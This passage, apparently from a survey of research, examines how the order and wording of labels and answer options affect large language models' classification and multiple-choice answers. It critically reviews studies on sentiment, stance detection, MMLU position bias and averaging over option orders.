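The count of positions probably covers all the texts. The paper describes it as covering only those whose answer changed, but also gives a distribution for the older classifier, whose answers never changed. If the count does cover all the texts, the scores, like pooled letter counts, mix how often answers changed with how strongly the changed answers leaned towards the top of the list. About 64% of the Banking77 texts kept their label, so part of the gap between the two datasets may reflect only how often answers changed.

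Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, points out that the published code always numbered the labels in the order they were listed, starting with "Label 1". ChatGPT may therefore have favored low numbers, which are more common in text than high ones, rather than early positions.

A test of Claude 3 the next year seemed to show much less sensitivity to label order. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, had Claude 3 Sonnet sort 2,000 short texts into six emotions and write out a probability for each. They tested five label orders: the default, its reverse and three random shuffles. Accuracy across the five was 0.542 ± 0.004, against 0.54 for the default order alone, a difference they call modest.

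Similar accuracies can hide many changed answers, however, and Wang, Szarvas and colleagues did not report how many changed.

The meaning of ±0.004 is also unclear. The paper calls it a variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.063, or six points of accuracy. That is hardly modest, so the figure may be a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But the results for log loss, a score that penalizes confident wrong answers, do not fit that reading. Log loss was 2.301 for the default order and 2.581 ± 0.05 over the five runs. If 0.05 were a standard deviation and the default run were one of the five, no run could lie more than about 0.1 from the mean, yet the default run is 0.28 below it. The reported figures therefore do not show whether order moved accuracy by less than a point or by several. Five of the 720 possible orders also give only a rough idea of the spread.

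Experiments with images show that models differ in which label positions they favor. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tested a model on whether an image supports a sentence ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The model often changed its answer to the same item across the six possible label orders. When "entailment" moved from first to last and the other two labels kept their relative order, the model chose it at a high rate. The model therefore seems to prefer labels at the end of the list, the opposite of ChatGPT's preference.

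In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025), grouping the labels by sentiment seems to have had an effect that a preference for early or late positions cannot explain. The standard prompt listed emotions alphabetically, and the alternatives put either all the positive or all the negative emotions first. Every model did worse with the negative emotions first. Yet most models, though not GPT-4o, leaned further towards positive answers under both groupings than with the alphabetical list. A preference for position alone would have pushed answers towards the positive emotions under one grouping and away from them under the other.

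### Label wording and label order

Stance detection asks whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Datasets for this task use different names for the same classes, such as agree and disagree, for and against, or pro and con. Li and colleagues used this variety to test the effects of label wording and order on the same tasks. They collected between 31 and 248 sets of label words for each of nine English datasets and tested them on three open models with zero-shot prompts.

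To measure the effect of order, they took the label sets that scored best and worst in the default order: 15 of each for two-label tasks, ten of each for three labels and two of each for four. They then tried every possible order of each set. The table gives the average size of the change in score, up or down, from the default order. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. (One dataset, rumoureval, uses a weighted variant.)

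| Dataset | Labels | Flan-T5-xl | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perspectrum | 2 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| ibmcs | 2 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| snopes | 2 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.126 |
| scd | 2 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| emergent | 3 | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.158 |
| semeval | 3 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| vast | 3 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| rumoureval | 4 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
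| arc | 4 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| **Mean** | | **0.025** | **0.055** | **0.079** |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that label order has limited influence on average is fair for Flan-T5, whose score moved by 1.5 to 3.6 points. It is less fair for Llama 3.1, whose score moved by eight points on average and by nearly 16 on the news dataset emergent. Llama 3.1 was also more sensitive than the older Llama 3 on eight of the nine datasets. The models always chose their most probable next token, so sampling noise did not cause these changes.

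The two-label rows are the strongest evidence in the table because they cover both possible label orders, and the 15 best and 15 worst sets include all but one of the 31 that Li and colleagues collected. Swapping the two labels changed Llama 3.1's score on snopes by an average of 12.6 points.

With labels in the default order, scores for the best and worst label wordings differed by more than 0.1 for every model on every dataset, and by more than 0.2 in over half the cases. On ibmcs, Llama 3.1 scored 0.898 with the best wording and 0.300 with the worst. Some label words nearly determined the answer. For example, when the choices were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" for every input on one dataset.

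Comparing these gaps with the effect of order can exaggerate the importance of wording, because each gap is between the two extremes of dozens of label sets, while the table gives average changes. The standard deviation across wordings is a better measure, and it shows that whether wording or order matters more depends on the model and the data. For Llama 3.1 on snopes, it is about 0.055, less than half the 0.126 change from swapping the labels. For Flan-T5 on scd, a set of online debates, it is about 0.095, three times the effect of a swap.

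Li and colleagues also report that wording changes how sensitive a model is to order. Reordering the best label sets could lower the score by more than 0.2 but never raised it by as much as 0.1. Reordering the worst sets could raise it substantially. They infer that some label sets do badly partly because the default order doesn't suit them.

But this pattern would appear even if every label set were equally sensitive. Suppose one pair of labels scores 0.75 in the default order and 0.65 when swapped, and another scores 0.65 and then 0.75. A researcher who ranks them by the default order will call the first pair good and the second poor. Swapping then lowers the "good" pair's score by ten points and raises the "poor" pair's by ten, although both pairs have the same average and the same sensitivity. Showing that good wording changes a model's sensitivity would require ranking the label sets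 by their average over all orders, ideally on different texts from those used to measure sensitivity.

They advise practitioners that someone who has already found good label words in one order will gain little from trying other orders, while someone who picked the words arbitrarily may gain a lot. This is sound advice for raising a score, but it doesn't make the answers more stable. The drops of more than 0.2 show that well-chosen words may work well only in the order in which they were chosen.

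Explaining the labels in the prompt did not reliably fix bad wording. It raised Llama 3's worst score on emergent from 0.388 to 0.560 but lowered Flan-T5's from 0.487 to 0.378.

### Reversing a five-point scale

An August 2026 study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues covers much newer models. In June they tested ten, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 200 sentences from film reviews. The prompt contained a numbered sentiment scale and 25 labelled examples. In the reversed version, the scale ran from "1: very positive" to "5: very negative", and the numbers beside the examples changed to match.

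With the models' sampling randomness set to the minimum, reversing the label order changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% of answers, or 17 to 39 answers on 200 sentences. The margin of error is about four points at the low end and more than five at the high end, so models in the middle of the range cannot be ranked with any confidence.

Reversing the labels leaves "neutral" in the middle, so the test cannot detect a preference for the middle position. Reversal also changes the meaning of the numbers. Because 5 is the top mark in most star ratings, a model may follow the reversed numbering less reliably, regardless of the order in which the labels are listed.

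Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested open models with the same kind of prompt on five datasets: two with five sentiment classes, a set of tweets, and two two-class tasks on hateful and offensive language. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, changed 12.7% of its answers on average when the labels were reordered. Gemma4-12B changed about 6%, and the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering changed about 22%. The reasoning version was three points more accurate than the ordinary one, even though its answers were less stable.

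### Sampling noise as a rival explanation

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero it takes the most probable token, though a hosted service may still return different answers to the same prompt.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for their repeated runs on the 200 sentences. The table shows how many answers changed and the average number of hidden tokens each model generated before its one-character reply.

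| Model | Hidden tokens | Answers that changed on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 126 | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 332 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 156 | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 512 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 268 | 16% |

The three noisiest models all generated over 150 hidden tokens, which gives randomness more chances to change the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated many hidden tokens but had little noise.

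Wang, Zhou and colleagues then compared this noise with the effect of reversal. They counted the sentences whose answer changed only when the list was reversed, and those whose answer changed only on a repeat. Reversal caused significantly more changes in six of the ten models. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the same answer to all 200 sentences on a repeat, but changed at least 8.5% of its answers when the list was reversed in the low-randomness test.

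Label order may still affect the other four models. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its answer for 16% of sentences on a repeat run and 21% when the label order was reversed, a difference of ten sentences. If the two kinds of change were independent, a five-point gap would be significant only with a sample of at least about 330 sentences.

Flip rates are also a weak way to detect an order effect when answers are noisy. Suppose a model labels a sentence positive 60% of the time under one order and 40% under the other, and negative otherwise. Two runs under the first order give different labels 48% of the time, and two runs under different orders do so 52% of the time, so a 20-point shift in the model's preference raises the flip rate by only four points. Running each order many times and comparing how often each label comes up would show the shift much more clearly.

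Wang, Cai and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature zero and did not repeat any prompt, so their figures include any remaining noise. That noise is unlikely to explain changes in a third or more of the answers, because newer models at a higher temperature changed at most 16% of their answers.

### The same test without examples

The 8.5% to 19.5% range comes from prompts with 25 labelled examples, which show the model which number goes with which sentiment. Zero-shot prompts lack this help. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of examples for Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over the five datasets:

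| Examples per class | Accuracy | Answers changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| 0 | 62.7% | 19.6% |

Without examples, the model was more accurate but changed its answers more often when the labels were reordered. The increase was about seven points, with a standard deviation of four points across datasets, and it comes from one small model.

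Another of their experiments suggests the same for more models. They built a zero-shot prompt to maximize Qwen3-8B's accuracy and also tried it on three other open models. Reversing the label order changed 21% of answers for Gemma3-12B, 24% for Granite-4-8B, 28% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Ministral-3-8B, compared with 9% to 14% for the same models with the standard 25-example prompt. The zero-shot prompt also differed in other ways, such as calling the labels "Option_1" to "Option_5" and spelling out the direction of the scale. On Qwen3-8B, each of those changes alone raised the rate by less than removing the examples did. The ten commercial models may well be less stable on zero-shot prompts than the headline range suggests, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not test them that way.

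### A suspicious result for word labels

The study reports one alarming increase that appears not to be real. When Qwen3-8B had to answer with words such as "very negative" instead of numbers, the share of answers changed by reversing the label order rose by 59.5 points, to about 72%, while accuracy hardly changed.

The scoring method is a likely explanation. The program converts each answer to a position on the original scale. With five labels, it subtracts 1 from the model's number for the original list and subtracts the number from 5 for the reversed list. This works for numeric answers. For example, "positive" is 4 in the original list and 2 in the reversed one, and both convert to 3. But the description of the probe gives no separate rule for answers given as words. If the program treats the word "positive" as 4 in both lists, the reversed answer converts to 1, which stands for "negative",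 and a model that gave the same answer twice is counted as having changed it.

With that error, a perfectly consistent model would appear to change every answer except "neutral". If answers were spread evenly over the classes, the apparent change rate would be 80% on the two five-class datasets, 67% on the three-class tweet dataset and 100% on the two-class tasks. The average would be 85%, not far from the reported 72%.

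Another prompt in the study strengthens the suspicion. It combined word labels with a bare instruction to classify the sentiment and did not list the labels, so there was no order to reverse. Yet the reported rates of change for four models from different developers were 82.0%, 82.4%, 82.7% and 84.0%. Either the two versions of the prompt were identical and the scoring produced the changes, or the reversed version attached the wrong words to the examples, labelling positive sentences "negative". Neither would be order sensitivity, so the 59.5-point rise should not count as evidence that word labels make models less stable. Li and colleagues, whose models also answered in words, found nothing comparable.

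The bare instruction with numbered labels, which raised the rate by 49 points, calls for similar caution. In that prompt, only the examples show that 1 now means "very positive". A model that keeps treating 5 as the best score will seem to change its answers, even though no list has been reordered.

### Fewer classes, and averaging two answers

Reducing the number of classes was the only change that reliably improved both accuracy and stability. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues merged the classes in the two five-class datasets into negative, neutral and positive, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 25 points, and the share of answers that changed when the label order was reversed fell by 16 points. With only negative and positive, accuracy rose by 44 points and the share of changed answers fell by 17 points.

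Much of this improvement follows automatically from merging the classes, because a model that wavers between "negative" and "very negative" changes its answer on the five-point scale but not on the two-class one. The two-class version also dropped the neutral sentences, which are probably among the hardest to classify. The result suggests that many of the changes on the five-point scale were between neighboring classes. Whether a shorter list is itself easier for the model is a separate question. Merging the original five-class answers afterwards, without querying the model again, would show how much of the improvement comes from the scoring alone.

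Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried combining the two answers for each sentence by averaging their class numbers and rounding the result. Accuracy fell by 1.07 points (standard deviation 1.92). The permutation average uses the model's probabilities instead. With class numbers, if the model answers "very negative" (1) under one order and "very positive" (5) under the other, the mean is 3, so the combined answer is "neutral", which the model didn't choose under either order.

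Rounding also determines the result in the more common case of two neighboring classes. The mean of 3 and 4 is 3.5, which rounds to 4, so the result is "positive" rather than "neutral" however confident the model was in either answer. On a two-class task, every disagreement averages to 1.5 and rounds to 2, so the result is always the second class. The one-point loss therefore reflects the effect of rounding class numbers, and is weak evidence of what averaging the probabilities would do.

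## Experiments that look for the cause

Reversing a list of labels moves the labels to new positions, usually gives them new option letters, and changes which labels come before each one. To separate these effects, researchers have mostly used multiple-choice exam questions, often from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each question has one right answer, which researchers can put anywhere in the list.

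### Putting the correct answer in a chosen place

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues moved the right answer to every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and measured zero-shot accuracy each time. The last column below shows the average accuracy over the four placements.

| Model | Original order | Answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Mean of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
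| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 57.2% |
| falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 50.5% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to option A, llama-30B beat gpt-3.5-turbo, although it had been 14 points behind on the original questions. Different models favored different letters, and the researchers found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

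Averaging accuracy over the four placements changes each model's original score by no more than about a point. MMLU's right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so gains and losses from a letter preference roughly cancel. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same on a teaching exam. Some models avoided D, but their ordinary scores were very close to the average over four placements. Classification tasks with uneven classes lack this balance, so the gains and losses may not cancel.

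The four accuracies also show how much of a score comes from the options' content. If a model ignores that content, its accuracy with the answer at A is the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for the other places. The four rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies do too, however strongly the model prefers one place. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used this test on 400 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, showing the models only the options because some of the questions can be answered from the options alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, and its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it strongly preferred the last place but still recognized some right answers. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the answer was, for a total of 2.01.

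### Best and worst orders for each question

Answer-moving applies one rule to all questions, while a harsher test uses the right answer to each question to choose its option order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) ran this harsher test on GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*.

| Questions | GPT-4: usual | Worst orders | Best orders | InstructGPT: usual | Worst orders | Best orders |
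|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 5 options | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3% | 91.4% |
| Logical deduction, 3 options | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6% | 98.7% |
| Abstract algebra, 4 options | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| High school chemistry, 4 options | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3% | 82.8% |
| Professional law, 4 options | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7% | 74.3% |

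The gap between best-order and worst-order accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. This share is 53% for GPT-4 on algebra. The any-change flip rate must be at least as high, because it also counts switches between two wrong answers. Nobody could obtain the best-order scores in practice. InstructGPT's best-order score on logical deduction is 98.7% because at least one order leads it to the right option for nearly every question.

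Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, reported only worst-case accuracy. They tried the possible orders of each question's answer options until the model made a mistake, and counted the question as correct only if it made none. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 6.2% for Llama2-7B, from 64.7% to 33.2% for Llama2-70B and from 64.8% to 40.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

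A worst-case score below 25% doesn't mean that a model is worse than a guesser. Zong and colleagues point out that many of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, but that is the chance of guessing right once, and a worst-case score requires the right answer in all 24 orders of a four-option question. A model that was right 95% of the time, independently in each order, would get all 24 right on only 29% of questions. Real models differ from this example because their errors cluster on the same questions.

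They also argue that a preference for certain places can't explain the drop. Llama2-7B scored at least 30.7% wherever they put the right answer, far above its worst-case 6.2%, so they conclude that the arrangement of the wrong options matters too. The arrangement does matter, but a preference for one letter can produce the same pattern. Suppose that in every question the right answer has weight 2, one tempting wrong option has weight 1, and the other two have 0, and that the model triples the weight of whichever option is at A. The model is then always right when the right answer is at A, and otherwise errs only when the tempting option is at A, which happens a third of the time. Moving the right answer through the four places would give 100% accuracy at A and 67% at each other place, but worst-case accuracy over all orders would be zero.

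Their trial of PriDe, the prior correction described earlier, is better evidence. Dividing A's probability by its prior would correct the imaginary model's answers in every order. In the real models, PriDe raised worst-case accuracy only from 6.2% to 6.4% for Llama2-7B and from 18.3% to 19.3% for Llama2-13B. A single set of letter weights evidently fails to correct most of the order sensitivity, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of it remains after averaging over rotations.

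### Letters or places

In an ordinary list, A is always first, so moving the correct answer can't show whether a model favors the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated letter from position in two ways. They calculated recall for each letter, which is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is that letter, and measured bias as the standard deviation of the recalls for A, B, C and D, in percentage points.

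Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in every position about equally often, so any difference between letters had to come from the letters themselves. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. They also removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, which cut the spread to 1.0 and left accuracy about the same (66.7%, compared with 67.2% before). They concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled didn't help, as the spread was 6.1.

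In their own results, however, removing the letters left a pronounced bias in llama-30B, vicuna-33B and falcon-40B, and slightly increased the bias in two Llama 2 models on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. They describe the remaining preference for certain positions as irregular and dependent on the model and the task.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a different conclusion by reversing letters and positions separately. In one test they kept the options in place and reversed the letters beside them. In another they reversed the list but kept each option's letter with it. They also tried the usual kind of reordering, which reverses the options but keeps the letters in order from A to D. The table shows the share of answers that changed on MMLU and on Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense.

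| Model and test | Only the letters reversed | Only the places reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro, MMLU | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Winogrande | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B, Winogrande | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, Winogrande | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letter in 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks. The Llama 2 rows are the clearest evidence that both preferences exist. The 7B model almost always chose the same position regardless of its letter, while the 13B model almost always chose the same letter regardless of its position. All three Llama 2 sizes scored between 44% and 49% on this two-option test, no better than guessing. The ordinary reordering test in the last column gives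 nearly the same result for all three.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomized letter and place independently in survey questions and also found mixed results, with both letter and place preferences on most questions. The preference for A was usually stronger than the preference for the first place, particularly in small models, and the place preference shrank more as models grew.

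There is less evidence from newer models. Ovcharov relabeled the exam options with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first position 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic and 9.0% with digits, and Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on position. But the rate for the last position did change, from 41.5% with Latin letters to 47.7% with Cyrillic and 31.0% with digits.

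Replacing A, B, C, D with 1, 2, 3, 4 can't settle the question, because the first option still gets the first symbol of a familiar series. A model that avoids whichever symbol begins the series would behave the same way. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on gpt-3.5-turbo, found a spread of 3.8 with digits and 6.8 with lower-case letters, and took it as support for the opposite view. Labels with no natural order, like the two-character codes in *When the Judge Acts*, avoid the problem.

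Removing the letters has its own flaw, because it also changes what the model has to write. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) varied the two separately. It tested 13 open models on 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked as right. The options had either letters or dashes beside them, and the model replied with either a letter or the full option. With letters and letter replies, some models scored above 95%. Having the model write out the option lowered scores more than replacing the letters with dashes did. With both changes, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

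A model could get those high scores by copying the examples in its prompt, so the scores don't measure a built-in preference. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and when Nowak and colleagues moved the right answer to a certain place, they moved it there in the examples too. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to copy. With the answers in their original scattered places, the models scored about 25%. Nowak and colleagues' closest test of place alone was on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where they left the examples unchanged. Using dashes and written-out answers there roughly halved the variance in accuracy between placements, on average, and reduced it for nine of the 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average reduction was about 1%.

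Part of the drop from 5.5 to 1.0 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from having the model write out the answer. In another task, removing the letters increased the bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write their own multiple-choice questions, and the models put the right answer first substantially more often when the options had no letters.

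*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of option-order bias as well established and its direction as disputed. The dispute seems to come from assuming that all models share one cause, when the Llama 2 results show that the cause can differ even within one model family. The dispute matters little for averaging over rotations, but it matters more for trying to fix the bias by deleting the option letters, since that can't remove a preference for certain positions.

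### Doubt between the options

A preference for certain letters or positions does not by itself explain why a model changes its answer to one question but not another. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that a model changes its answer when it is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and that the positions of those options then influence its choice. This complements the letter and position explanations, since a fixed preference mainly affects questions on which the model is unsure.

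Their evidence for the conjecture is indirect because they had no access to the models' confidence. InstructGPT was also order-sensitive on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, and many of these questions had near-synonyms among their options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions whose answers didn't change. They also had the models rank the options and then removed all but the top two. GPT-4's accuracy on the common-sense questions was then 84.2%, compared with 84.3% for the full list, so its mistakes came mostly from choosing between its two top-ranked options.

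The gap between best and worst orders also rose with the error rate across benchmarks. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model changed more answers in those of MMLU's 57 subjects where they were less accurate. This is partly because high accuracy limits the flip rate.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, came closer to a causal test by varying the level of uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. They asked five models, including Gemini 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, 7,609 questions in Italian, presenting the two possible answers to each in both orders. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage containing the right answer. In the next, they removed the passage, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. In the hardest, they replaced both answers with irrelevant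 ones, leaving no good reason to prefer either.

Position bias was nearly absent when the passage was included and grew steeply as uncertainty increased. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three levels of uncertainty without a numerical scale aren't enough to show that. The comparison between the first two versions is the most useful because they differ only in the evidence. The version with two irrelevant answers shows what a model does when it has no basis for choosing, a situation few real questions resemble. Labruna and colleagues also tested pairs of long answers rated by people and pairs of arguments from an online debating forum, and found that position bias was especially strong in these subjective judgments.

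Labruna and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that position bias is secondary to letter preference. But swapping Option 1 and Option 2 changes both an answer's number and its position, so the design can't separate the two effects. The results do support the claim that a preference, whichever kind it is, has more influence when the evidence is weak.

Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit the same explanation. Ovcharov found that with the exam question hidden, the model chose B 59% of the time and A only 2%. In a separate study with the questions visible, its accuracy on English MMLU varied by 8.1 points across the four placements when it answered directly, and by 1.5 points when it reasoned first. The two studies used different questions and languages, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a strong preference may affect a model's answers only when it is unsure.

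### Reasoning, size and language in current models

The separate study, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek V4 (1.6 trillion). The models either answered directly or reasoned first, prompted by "Let's think step by step", with and without five worked examples. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst placement of the right answer.

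| Model | Direct, no examples | Step by step, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
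| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning shrinks the effect in most current models, at least on English exam questions. Without examples, it reduced the gap in six of the eight models and lowered the average from 8.0 points to about 3.5. GPT-5.2's gap didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew slightly. With examples, reasoning widened GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points. The benefit seems larger than it was in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that the same instruction only reduced the spread of gpt-3.5-turbo's recalls on MMLU from 5.5 to 4.5 and left it about the same on ARC.

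Li, Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but the pattern is weak among the others. When the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek V4 had a larger gap than either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B.

Reasoning helped less outside English. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested. Results measured in English may therefore not hold for texts in another language.

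They also tested models in thinking mode, where a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. This reduced the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek V4 already had a small gap and became less accurate. Their description of thinking models as nearly immune to position bias is too broad.

- A small gap in overall accuracy can hide many changed answers.
- *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models comparing pairs of responses consistently favored the last one. The bias was much weaker on factual questions than on matters of preference.
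- DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used over 1,300 tokens per item in Ovcharov's hidden-question test and still picked D three times as often as A.

Reasoning probably reduces order sensitivity by helping the model work out which option is right, so it helps less when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one. That would also explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed more answers than the ordinary version when Wang, Zhou and colleagues reversed a sentiment scale. Whether a review is "positive" or "very positive" is closer to a matter of preference than to an exam question, and more reasoning may not make the answer clearer.

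### Carrying the results over to class labels

The finding most likely to carry over is that label order matters most when the model is unsure. A review on the border between neutral and positive, for example, should be among the texts whose labels change with the order. Researchers can test this by averaging each text's label probabilities over all the orders, sorting the texts by the gap between their top two averaged probabilities, and comparing how often labels change at different gap sizes. The gap from a single order would be misleading because it already includes the effect of that order.

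One of the worst-case tests uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, which closely resembles classification because its options are the same each time. Llama2-7B was right on 61.8% of the questions in the original order but on only 8.2% in both orders, so swapping the options turned more than half of all its answers from right to wrong. InternLM-20B fell only from 85.2% to 82.9%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 87.9% to 81.4%, so two fixed labels don't necessarily make a model unstable.

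Answer-moving needs some adaptation because putting the right label first for every text would require changing the label order from text to text, which no real classifier does. A researcher can instead use the K rotations to calculate the recall of each class at each position, which gives nine numbers for three sentiment labels. If all three classes have their highest recall when listed first, the model favors the first position. If only "neutral" gains from being first, the effect is specific to that label, and a single correction for each letter would misestimate it. This method takes no more prompts than the rotation average and doesn't confuse a class that is hard to recognize with a position that the model avoids.

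The arrangement of rival options probably matters more for class labels than for exam questions, where the most tempting wrong answer changes position from question to question and its effects partly average out. In a fixed list, "neutral" has the same neighbors and the same main rival for every text. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that GPT-4's bias on five-option questions was strongest when its two leading options were first and last, and weakest when they were adjacent at the top. Listing easily confused labels together might make answers more stable, though the study tested only exam questions. Grouping them would also make the rotations less balanced for those labels.

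Removing the option letters is more practical for classification than for exams. Zheng and colleagues advise against it because most models became less accurate. They attribute the drop to their scoring method, which for open models compared the probability of each option's full text. Class names are short and the same for every item, so a model can write the name itself, as the stance-detection models of Li, Zhao and Scarton did. A list without letters still has a first and a last place, so the researcher would still need to vary the order.

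## Experiments that average over orders

To test averaging, researchers ask a model each question once, ask it again with the options in several orders, combine those answers, and score both versions on the same items. Averaging can raise or lower accuracy, but if the experiment uses every order, sensitivity has to fall to zero, so that result is no evidence that the method works.

### All 24 orders of four options

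In 2024, Liusie and colleagues gave four open models each question in all 24 orders of its four options and averaged the probabilities. Two were versions of FlanT5, which had already been trained on many tasks, including multiple-choice exams, and two were versions of Llama 2 tuned for chat. The main test was RACE++, a set of English reading-comprehension questions written for Chinese students.

The sensitivity column shows how much a model's probabilities differ, on average, between two option orders. It gives the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move between options to turn one set into the other. The other columns give accuracy on RACE++.

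| Model | Sensitivity, single order | Single order | One weight per letter | Letter weights fitted to each question | Average of all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.09 | 86.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.10 | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 0.67 | 61.2% | 61.9% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 0.43 | 71.3% | 71.8% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

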